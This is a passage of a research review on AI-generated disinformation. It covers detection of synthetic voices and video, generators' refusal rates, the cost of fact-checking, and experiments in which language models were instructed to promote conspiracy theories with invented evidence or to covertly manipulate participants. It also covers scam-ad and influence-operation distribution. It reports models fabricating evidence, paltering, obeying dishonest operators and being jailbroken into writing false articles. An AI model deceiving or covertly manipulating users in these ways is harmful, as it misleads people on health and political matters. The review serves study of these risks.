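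Other tests of voices give similar results. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues, in which people judged a cloned voice to be the same person as the real speaker about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time. According to the survey, short training in what to listen for helps only modestly. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested listeners on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and found that their average accuracy was below chance. They judged many of the human recordings to be artificial. They also took hesitations, pauses and emotion as signs of a human speaker, but voice generators increasingly reproduce these.

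Results for video vary more. *Is this real?*, published in January 2026, reviews earlier studies in which people correctly classified between 58% and 89% of videos, compared with at most 65% of still faces. Some of that range probably comes from which videos the researchers chose. The studies also used older fakes, so 89% may be too high for current ones.

Baydili and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people struggled to tell tweets by OpenAI's GPT-3 from tweets by humans. The participants also rated GPT-3's false tweets as true more often than false tweets by humans. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and later models write more fluently, so telling their text from human text has probably not become easier. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a large study across several countries in which people often performed at or below chance with images, audio and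 text.

### Whether media generators refuse

A disinformation campaign that wants a fake video of a doctor needs a generator that will make it. In two 2024 reports, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested whether generators would produce false political content. *Fake Image Factories* tested four image generators with 160 requests for pictures supporting false election stories, and 41% succeeded. *Attack of the Voice Clones* tested six voice generators with requests for false statements in the voices of well-known politicians, and 193 of 240 attempts (80%) produced a convincing clip. In October 2025, NewsGuard gave a leading video generator 20 false claims and obtained videos supporting 16 of them.

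These high rates come from small tests of older versions of the tools, and most of the claims were about politics or news. The rates are therefore a weak guide to how often a current generator would depict a false medical claim. In the more recent Brennan Center test, every image tool produced at least some deceptive pictures, which suggests that the problem persists, though the test doesn't give a rate for each tool.

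An image generator also has less information than a language model for judging whether a request is harmful. A picture of a doctor holding a bottle of pills is harmless until someone adds a caption saying that the pills cure cancer, and the generator may never receive that caption. Wang and colleagues used two general-purpose image generators to produce all 1,280 X-rays showing disease that their study called for. Their purpose was legitimate, but the same images would be false evidence if someone presented them as a patient's scans. A voice generator does receive the script, so it could in principle screen the claim as well as check whether the speaker has consented. If it checks only for consent, it will not block a false claim voiced by an invented doctor.

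### The cost of checking

Huang and colleagues' benchmark measures how much work a false article creates for fact-checkers. It covers 5,880 attempts: seven models, each with seven methods of requesting the content, on 60 topics and two tasks. One task was to invent a story, and the other was to rewrite a real article so that it misled. A language model rated each article on five scales, and its ratings agreed reasonably well with those of two people on a sample of 100. The scales covered how many checkable claims the article made, how much harm it could do, how authoritative its sources looked, how closely it resembled real journalism and how much effort it would take to verify. The main score combines these ratings with the models' willingness to write:

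score = share of usable outputs × share not refused × average rating

For invented stories, plain requests scored 7.7% and the most successful method of bypassing the safeguards scored 69.0%. Most of that gap comes from refusals. Bypassing the safeguards produced many more articles, but the average rating of how troublesome they were rose only from 58% to 70%.

The rewritten articles were deceptive in a different way. With one method, the checking agent found support for 83% of their claims, compared with about 96% for the original articles. A reader who checked a few sentences would probably find them accurate and could easily miss the distortion.

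On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, or 12.4 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for the most expensive model to 169 for the cheapest. Nearly all of this variation came from the cost of writing, which ranged from 0.13 to 4.34 cents, while checking always cost between 15 and 22 cents. Web searches, four or five per article, made up about two-thirds of the checking cost.

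The averages leave out refused requests. The models refused roughly three-quarters of plain requests, but even if each refusal had cost as much as a finished article, a usable article would have cost about 3.3 cents, a fifth of the price of checking it.

The figures probably understate the cost of fact-checking by people, because the checker was an AI agent. A human fact-checker who earns $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on an article costs $5, about 340 times the average cost of writing it. The agent also failed to settle some claims that required an expert or data that isn't public.

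A medical example shows where the effort goes. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation of Facebook accounts that publish AI-made health content, found posts claiming that "fruit can starve cancer". Imagine a longer version in which a named oncologist at a famous hospital reports that a fruit-only diet shrank tumours in most of 214 patients. It explains that the diet deprives cancer cells of sugar, cites a journal paper and quotes a grateful patient. To refute it, a reader would need to take several steps:

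1. **Find the oncologist.** If the hospital's staff list and the medical register have no such person, the name is probably invented. If the person exists, the reader still has to find out whether they said it.
2. **Find the paper.** A search of a medical database may show that it doesn't exist. If it does, the reader has to read it, since it may be about mice or a different diet.
3. **Find the trial.** Public registries list many trials on patients, but not all of them, so a missing entry is a warning sign rather than proof.
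4. **Test the explanation.** Many tumours do take up a lot of glucose, a kind of sugar, and doctors use this to find them on scans. But fruit contains sugar, and the liver makes glucose when food supplies too little, so the diet cannot cut off the tumour's supply.
5. **Check the patient.** This is usually impossible. Even if the recovery was real, the patient may also have had surgery or chemotherapy.

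The first three steps apply to only one version of the article, so a reader has to repeat them if a model changes the oncologist, the journal and the number of patients. The fourth step takes more knowledge, but it refutes every version that relies on the same explanation, so fact-checkers can reuse it.

Most readers can look up the diet on a cancer charity's website and find out in a minute or two whether doctors recommend it. This is much faster than refuting the article by tracing each reference, but it works only for people who trust the charity, and a model can easily add a paragraph claiming that charities and drug companies are hiding the cure.

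## Can a model told to mislead change what people believe and do?

An article that looks credible may not change anyone's mind, so researchers measure persuasion by asking people what they believe, randomly assigning what each person sees, and then asking again. In most of these experiments with language models, participants don't read an article but chat for a few minutes with a model that has hidden instructions to argue for one side. The results are therefore more relevant to a chatbot whose operator wants to deceive its users than to a campaign that posts false articles.

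Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand first used the method to weaken false beliefs. According to MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), they had GPT-4 Turbo talk with more than 2,000 people who believed a conspiracy theory. After conversations averaging 8.4 minutes, belief had fallen by about 20%, and about a quarter of the participants had given up the theory. The effect was just as large two months later. The team concluded that many believers had never heard a detailed answer to their particular reasons. The usual explanation had been that such beliefs meet deep psychological needs, so evidence can't shift them. A model can give anyone such detailed answers, and it can just as easily give them reasons to believe a conspiracy theory.

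### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. Participants typically sent four or five messages before rating the theory again.

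Starting with undecided people leaves room for belief to move either way. It also avoids comparing believers with sceptics, who differ in many other respects. But the results don't show whether a model could persuade someone who had already rejected a theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

Three of the experiments used GPT-4o. One used a version that the research group FAR.AI had retrained so that it almost never refused, and another used the standard version with OpenAI's safeguards in place. In both, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, they told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

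| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1,092 | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, true claims only | 818 | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

When allowed to lie, the standard model and the retrained one promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as they debunked them. The standard model's safeguards made little difference, because both models tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

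Because no participants had a neutral conversation, random assignment establishes only the gap between the two groups, about 26 points for the retrained model. The table's split of that gap into a rise of 13.6 and a fall of 12.1 assumes that people's ratings would otherwise have stayed the same, an assumption Costello and colleagues base on earlier experiments. If ratings would have risen two points anyway, the true effects would be a rise of 11.6 and a fall of 14.1.

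The averages also don't show that large changes in belief were more common after debunking than after promotion. In the experiment with the retrained model, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Promotion more often made people slightly more suspicious, while debunking more often made them abandon the theory.

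Some participants came to believe false claims much more strongly. In one example chosen by the team, a participant was unsure whether the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After standard GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, the participant's rating rose from 49 to 99.

People rated the retrained model's arguments higher when it promoted a theory (4.11 out of 5) than when it debunked one (3.84), and they said they learned more new information from the promotion. Their trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and 0.37 after debunking. One likely reason for these differences is that the promoting model agreed with a suspicion the person already partly held, while the debunking model had to contradict it. The differences are less certain than the changes in belief. The difference in trust was only marginal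 with the standard model, and a pooled analysis near the end of the paper shows higher ratings for debunking, which conflicts with the figures for the separate experiments.

Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political identification, age and religiosity were not reliably related to how much people were persuaded.

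### Correcting the false belief

The researchers could not ethically leave participants with new false beliefs, so they corrected those beliefs straight away. Participants who had heard arguments for a theory first read that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a second copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. Among participants who had talked to the retrained model, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Among those who had talked to the standard model, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had reached 99 ended at 10.

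People who are told that an AI misled them might doubt everything it said, true or false. The fourth experiment tested this by giving the same kind of corrective conversation to people whose theory the model had debunked, and their belief in the theory did not rise again. The corrections therefore seem to work through their content, not only by discrediting the AI.

This correction came within minutes, answered the exact claims the person had heard, and reached everyone who needed it. Few people outside an experiment would get one as good, and someone deceived by a health chatbot may never find out. Because the team corrected everyone, the experiments also can't show how long a false belief from a chatbot lasts if nobody challenges it.

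### Misleading people with true statements

Instructing the model to use only true claims cut the effect of promotion by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Even when the model did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the effect it had when it was free to lie.

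The remaining effect came largely from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. To promote the chemtrails theory, for instance, a model could point out that governments have seeded clouds with silver iodide to make rain, and that the US Navy secretly sprayed bacteria over San Francisco in 1950. Neither fact is evidence that the trails behind airliners contain drugs.

Paltering, or misleading with true statements, was common even when the models had permission to lie. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points with the retrained model and 11.5 with the standard one, close to the averages for all conversations. A fact-checker checking such a conversation claim by claim may find little to flag, as with the rewritten news articles in Huang and colleagues' benchmark.

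The evidence for the truth instruction has two weaknesses. The team did not register that experiment in advance and labels its results exploratory. The comparison with the standard model is also not randomised, because the team recruited a separate group for the experiment, who were on average about 11 years younger than those who talked to the model without the instruction. Debunking worked about equally well on both groups, which suggests that they were similarly open to persuasion. The instruction is limited as a defence because an operator who wants to mislead people will leave it out.

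### Newer models and public posts

The fourth experiment gave 1,272 people one of four newer models, each with its developer's default safeguards and permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims when arguing for it | Belief after instructions to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
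| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

When told to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. As a result, the people it was supposed to mislead became less convinced of their theories. Costello and colleagues see this as evidence that developers can build a version of the truth instruction into a capable model. The other three models show that developers don't always do so. All four models have since had successors.

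Claude's 97% fits the pattern in the health audits, where Claude models refused users' requests for falsehoods but sometimes obeyed a dishonest operator. The share of Claude's claims that were false was about half that of Grok or Gemini, yet Claude was at least as persuasive. The models differ in many other ways, but this is further evidence that making more false claims doesn't necessarily make a model more persuasive.

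The team also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2 points. After promotion, the share who would publish a favourable post rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, neither quite statistically significant, and did not clearly change with Gemini.

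Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. Over the whole sample, debunking changed posts 28 times as much as promotion did, but that figure includes conversations in which GPT-5.2 declined to promote anything. When the model complied, the ratio was about three. The posts were imaginary because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories. If the pattern holds for real posts, people misled by a chatbot would spread less of the falsehood than their change in belief suggests.

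### Choices about policies, investments and supplements

In the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues also asked people to give up money, which an imaginary post does not require. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, all using Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky fund, or chose between two food supplements. The researchers invented the funds and the supplements.

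Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards. The rest talked to Gemini, which covertly tried to move them towards one option. Its instructions were to manipulate half of this group and not to deceive the other half.

The cards were also biased. People the team wanted to steer towards the risky fund saw three points for it and three against the safe one. The comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, which is less than the full effect of hearing only one side.

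Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who experienced it divided by the number who did not. Take the investors whose starting choice didn't conflict with the option they were about to hear praised. After talking to Gemini with manipulative instructions, 316 of them strengthened their view, meaning that they moved at least halfway from their starting point to the extreme, and 328 did not. Among those who read the cards, 99 did and 489 did not. The odds ratio is

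(316 / 328) / (99 / 489) = 4.76

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that Gemini and the cards did equally well. People were about 2.9 times as likely to strengthen their view (49% versus 17%), not 4.76 times, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities.

In the table, the number before each slash is for manipulative instructions and the number after it is for instructions not to deceive. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

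| Outcome | Policy | Investments | Supplements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Switched sides | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or risked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, where it did worse than the cards in one comparison. When it had instructions not to deceive, 50% of people strengthened their preference for a supplement, compared with 58% of those who read the cards. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's own summary, also describes the AI as least effective on health.

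Much of that weakness is due to how well the cards worked on health. They strengthened the views of 58% of people in the health task but only 17% in the investment task. Gemini with manipulative instructions also strengthened more people's views on health (59%) than on investments (49%). The health cards were reviews from people who had tried the supplements, while the investment cards gave analysts' opinions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the reviews may have been more appealing. They also report that people found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about supplements, possibly because its health safeguards kept it close to the information in its instructions. The result is little reassurance about false health claims, since a few invented testimonials were about as persuasive as a conversation with a leading model.

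People's actions changed less than their opinions. About 40% of people signed a petition on the policy after talking to the manipulative Gemini, compared with 34% after reading the cards. In the investment task, 62% staked some of a small bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52%. For supplements, 11% gave up money for a trial, compared with 10%.

Manipulative tactics seem to have contributed little. In the policy conversations, Gemini used them in more than three times as large a share of its replies when instructed to, but the two sets of instructions produced no significant difference in any policy outcome. People were less likely to end up agreeing in conversations that included appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those that included attacks on an opposing group. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt when somebody was already resisting.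 The counts of these tactics are also rough, because the language model that made them was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones.

Participants in India behaved differently from the others in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons. In the policy and health tasks, they were more likely to sign, seek advice or give up money, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. But these comparisons combine people who talked to Gemini with people who read the cards, so they don't show that Gemini manipulated Indians more easily. Indian participants may have been more willing to agree to any request from the researchers. The policies, funds and sums of money also differed between countries.

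### What makes a model persuasive

If fear and guilt add little to a model's persuasiveness, other factors must explain it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested possible factors in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. In each conversation, the model tried one of several strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values and plain evidence. People rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

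The most persuasive strategy was telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence, which shifted opinion by 10.6 points. Telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and telling it to appeal to moral values shifted opinion by less than that. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the combinations of model, instructions and training that the team tested.

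Tailoring the arguments to the individual, a common fear about AI propaganda, added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, whereas in the British experiments a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word text with one model and 52% more persuasive with another. The British estimate is hard to dismiss because the samples were very large. It implies that a short written message keeps about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, which gives a rough way to apply the research to false articles.

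Larger models were more persuasive, but training mattered more than size. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose among several candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly equal to that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without bypassing the safeguards on any leading model.

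The models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of those were inaccurate.

The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. Telling a large open-weight model to use fabricated information made it no more persuasive, though this is weak evidence by itself because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

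This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where banning false claims removed most of the effect of promoting a theory. The difference is probably due to the subjects. On questions such as tax or transport policy, either side can be supported with plenty of true arguments, so inventing evidence adds little. Few true claims support a false conspiracy theory, so a model that can't invent evidence has to mislead with true statements or argue against the theory. Most false health claims are closer to conspiracy theories in this respect.

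Hause Lin and colleagues found a similar role for facts in experiments on real elections. Chatbots instructed to be respectful and fact-based argued for one of the main candidates in the United States, Canada or Poland (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Talking about policy persuaded people more than talking about the candidates' personalities. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, around four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Rand, who led the work, told Scientific American that the overall shift was a couple of points.

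The chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though they were instructed to stick to facts. A model instructed to be truthful can still make false claims when its own knowledge is wrong or incomplete.

### From agreeing to acting

The best evidence that a chatbot can change what people do comes from two experiments with real petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), leading models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to support one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign, a person had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat about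 a neutral topic. It also made people more likely to donate to the organisation behind the petition.

These effects are larger than the gain of about six points in the Google DeepMind study, where the comparison group had only read one-sided cards. The petitions were also for existing campaigns, so signing one had a real purpose.

The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of the eight strategies, focusing on facts changed people's views of the petition the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies increased signing by 23.7 points. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing was only 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5, so the experiments don't establish that the two effects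 are unrelated.

Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while petition signatures came mostly from people who already did. A chatbot may therefore do more by prompting sympathetic people to act than by converting opponents. If the same is true of false health claims, the people most at risk would be those who already doubt a vaccine or treatment, and an experiment that measured only beliefs could miss the harm. Signing a petition is a small step, though, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to decisions such as vaccination.

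### What carries over to ordinary life

All of these experiments put people in an unusual position. Researchers recruited them and gave them a subject to discuss, and most were in a survey they had to finish. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. In the Google DeepMind policy task, participants could not leave the browser window, so they could not look anything up. According to King's summary, behaviour in this setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

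The invented products and tiny sums could bias the results in either direction. Participants can't have heard about a made-up fund from a friend or a newspaper, so they have to rely on what the chatbot tells them, which should make them easier to persuade. But people with real savings or a real illness at stake might be more careful or more desperate.

Measuring beliefs straight after a conversation also overstates the lasting effect. When the British team measured beliefs again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. By contrast, the effect of the 2024 debunking had not faded after two months.

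Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closest to testing ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search and a phone app, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income at the end.

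Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the effect would be roughly 1 percentage point for the covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

One reason for the gap is that the subject rarely came up. Even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. A chatbot could force a subject into unrelated conversations, but users notice when this happens, as they did in May 2025 when Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball.

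The chatbot rarely had an opening to raise the subject, but that explains only part of the gap. If the 40% who heard nothing about it did not change their opinions, the average effect on everyone else was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark is evidently much weaker than a discussion, and some of its effect may have faded by the final survey, which measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot similarly instructed to favour it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later.

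The field experiment is strong evidence that a general-purpose chatbot could not easily shift its users' politics without their noticing. It is weaker evidence about false health information, because the chatbot argued for ordinary positions on a policy and had no instructions to lie. More importantly, it had to wait for a chance to bring up the policy, whereas someone who asks a health chatbot whether a supplement will help has already chosen the subject and wants an answer. That exchange is more like the open conversation at the end of the experiment, except that the user has no reason to expect persuasion.

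## How does false content reach people?

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers recruited the audience and chose the subject. Outside experiments, people who spread false content have to find their own audience. Sellers of dubious remedies build a following on social media or buy advertisements, while influence operations use fake accounts and front organisations. False content can also affect people through other AI systems, when a chatbot repeats it or an agent acts on it.

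### From a video to a shop

The commercial route starts with a video that makes people stop scrolling. Some of them follow the account and become an audience for its later posts, some of which lead to a shop. Maldita.es documented this in September 2026 on Facebook, where it found 232 profiles and pages, in English and Spanish, that published AI-generated health advice under the names of supposed doctors, grandparents and healers. Together they had more than 81.5 million followers. Similar accounts also operate on YouTube.

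One account belonged to a "Dr Alejandro Gómez", though there is no evidence that he exists. In a video with more than 19,000 views, he claimed that four fruits starve cancer cells. The post offered an ebook to viewers who commented "NATURAL", and the word filled the comments section. These comments probably help the account because they identify viewers who want more, and because platforms tend to show posts with many comments to more people. Other accounts linked directly to shops, including one in English and one in Spanish that linked to a €29.59 supplement on Amazon.

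Of the 37 accounts that posed as doctors, 29 were in Spanish. All 29 published misinformation about illness, and 12 made unsupported claims about cancer. The disguises were often careless. One account called itself "Dra Barbara", but its profile picture named a "Dr K. Smith".

Google's Gemini detected a watermark in the Gómez video, which shows that its maker used Google's AI tools. Nothing suggests that the maker had to bypass a safeguard.

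The accounts have 81.5 million followers in total, an average of about 351,000 each, but this total doesn't show how many people saw the false claims. Someone who follows five of the accounts counts five times, some followers may be fake, and most people miss many posts from the accounts they follow. Only the sellers and the shops know how many followers bought anything.

### Buying an audience

Advertisers can reach people without having any followers. They upload a video, set a budget and choose an audience. Software reviews the ad, and if it passes, the platform shows it to the users who seem most likely to respond. Those who click usually land on an outside website that takes their money. Scammers used an AI likeness of Mark Cuban, an American billionaire who co-founded an online pharmacy, in diabetes ads on Facebook, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew* (2026).

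A campaign like this can pay for its own growth as long as

buyers per 1,000 views × profit per sale > price of 1,000 views

Suppose a seller pays $10 per 1,000 views of a false claim and earns $40 per sale before advertising costs. The seller breaks even with one buyer per 4,000 views and can spend any profit on more views. The claim can therefore keep spreading even if almost everyone ignores it. An influence operation has no sales revenue to reinvest, so its sponsor has to pay for every view.

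The other limit on such a campaign is the platform's review. *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes internal documents according to which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, blocked ads only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. A high threshold protects honest businesses from mistakes, but it lets through an ad rated 90% likely to be a scam. If that rating is accurate, about 900 of every 1,000 such ads are scams and about 100 are honest.

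The threshold also implies a view of how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that an ad is a scam, *H* the cost of running a scam and *C* the cost of blocking an honest ad. Blocking is the better choice when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

At a probability of 0.95, the two sides are equal if *C* is 19 times *H*. A company that set its threshold this way would be counting one wrongly blocked ad as heavily as 19 scams. Meta may have chosen 0.95 for other reasons, but a company that counted its users' losses as its own would probably have chosen a lower threshold.

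Scam ads also earn Meta money. According to the OECD entry, harmful ads generated up to 10% of Meta's annual revenue, and da Costa's *Mark Cuban Accuses Facebook of Running AI Deepfake Scams* reports an estimate of $16 billion. IBTimes UK adds that Meta's files show the company judged the potential fines to be far smaller than this revenue. The 10% figure covers ads for all scams and prohibited products, whether or not they use AI, so the share from false health claims is unknown.

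Meta has little reason to fear that such material will drive advertisers away. Jeff Horwitz, who shared a Pulitzer Prize for Reuters' reporting on Meta and scams (The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*), told the BBC that low-quality content had never hurt the company's advertising figures. Rijo (2026) reports in *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC* that quarterly advertising revenue had risen 27% to $59.36 billion.

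Ad review sometimes fails even when the decision is easy. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, found that many of the ads for these apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, came from repeat offenders who were easy to detect. If Meta misses a known advertiser of a banned product, it will probably also miss a new advertiser whose ads feature a plausible-looking doctor. In December 2026, the European Union made a preliminary finding that Meta had not done enough to stop AI-made scam ads, and the finding could lead to a fine, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *EU preliminary findings say Meta failed to curb AI-generated ad scams* (2026).

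### What followers, views and likes measure

An influence operation has no measure of success equivalent to a seller's sales, so outsiders usually rely on the numbers that platforms display. These include followers (accounts that have subscribed), views (times the platform counted a post as seen) and engagement (likes, comments and shares). None of these numbers measures belief, because some people share a post to mock it and many who believe it never react.

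*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, gives the example of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts. As many as 126 million Facebook users could have seen its posts between 2015 and 2017. That number excludes Twitter, Instagram and YouTube, and doesn't measure how often each person saw a post or whether it affected them. In May 2016, the agency also organised two opposing rallies in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other. Nobody can say whether that was a success without knowing what the Russians wanted.

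An influence operation known as Stop News used an AI newsreader whose YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI (2025) found no evidence that anyone had shared them elsewhere or that news media had cited them. One of the newsreader's TikTok videos had 63,300 views and another had 87, so the average is a poor guide to how many views a typical video had.

Measuring a campaign's effect on belief would require polls before, during and after it. Even then, a change in opinion about a subject such as the war in Ukraine could have many causes. Investigators also tend to discover a campaign after it has started, which is too late for the first poll.

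### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo proposes tracking where the content travels instead. An operation first places its content, perhaps in a Facebook group or an email to a journalist. A breakout happens when real people carry it into a new community, onto another platform or into the news. His scale has six categories.

| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A burst of 15,000 tweets against Polish protesters in 2017, which died out within hours |
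| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several | A pro-Chinese network with hundreds of accounts, which reacted only to each other's posts |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before news media covered it |
| 4 | Mainstream news media | A false story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people | WikiLeaks' offer to publish emails that Russian hackers stole from the Democratic Party |
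| 6 | A change in policy or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The resignation of the party's chair after the emails came out |

A category describes an operation at one moment, so the operation's rating can rise or fall over time. It describes potential rather than actual impact, because a politician may repeat a false claim to an audience that rejects it. Category 6 is odd because a call for violence qualifies even if hardly anyone reads it.

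The scale works best for campaigns that need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale misses operations that work by building relationships or joining communities. A fake persona that befriends ten government advisers could do more damage than one with a million views and still rank in Category 1.

Ratings can also be wrong. OpenAI put Stop News in Category 3 in October 2024, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Later research by the French agency VIGINUM and others showed that the partnerships were probably fictional.

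### Operations that barely spread

OpenAI's reports on the influence operations it has shut down are a main source of evidence on the covert route. None of the five operations in an early report scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, and several of those from 2026 scored little higher.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two campaigns that probably came from China. In one, which OpenAI calls "Data Center Bandwagon", the operators posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. They had ChatGPT write short comments and edit images, then posted the results beside links to real news stories. The other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons against American trade policy.

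Most of this content could be produced without bypassing safeguards, because asking for an opinion about electricity prices is legitimate, and the deception was in who appeared to hold that opinion. ChatGPT did refuse to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. One group's internal report described a plan to create believable everyday personas and combine ordinary posts with paid Facebook ads.

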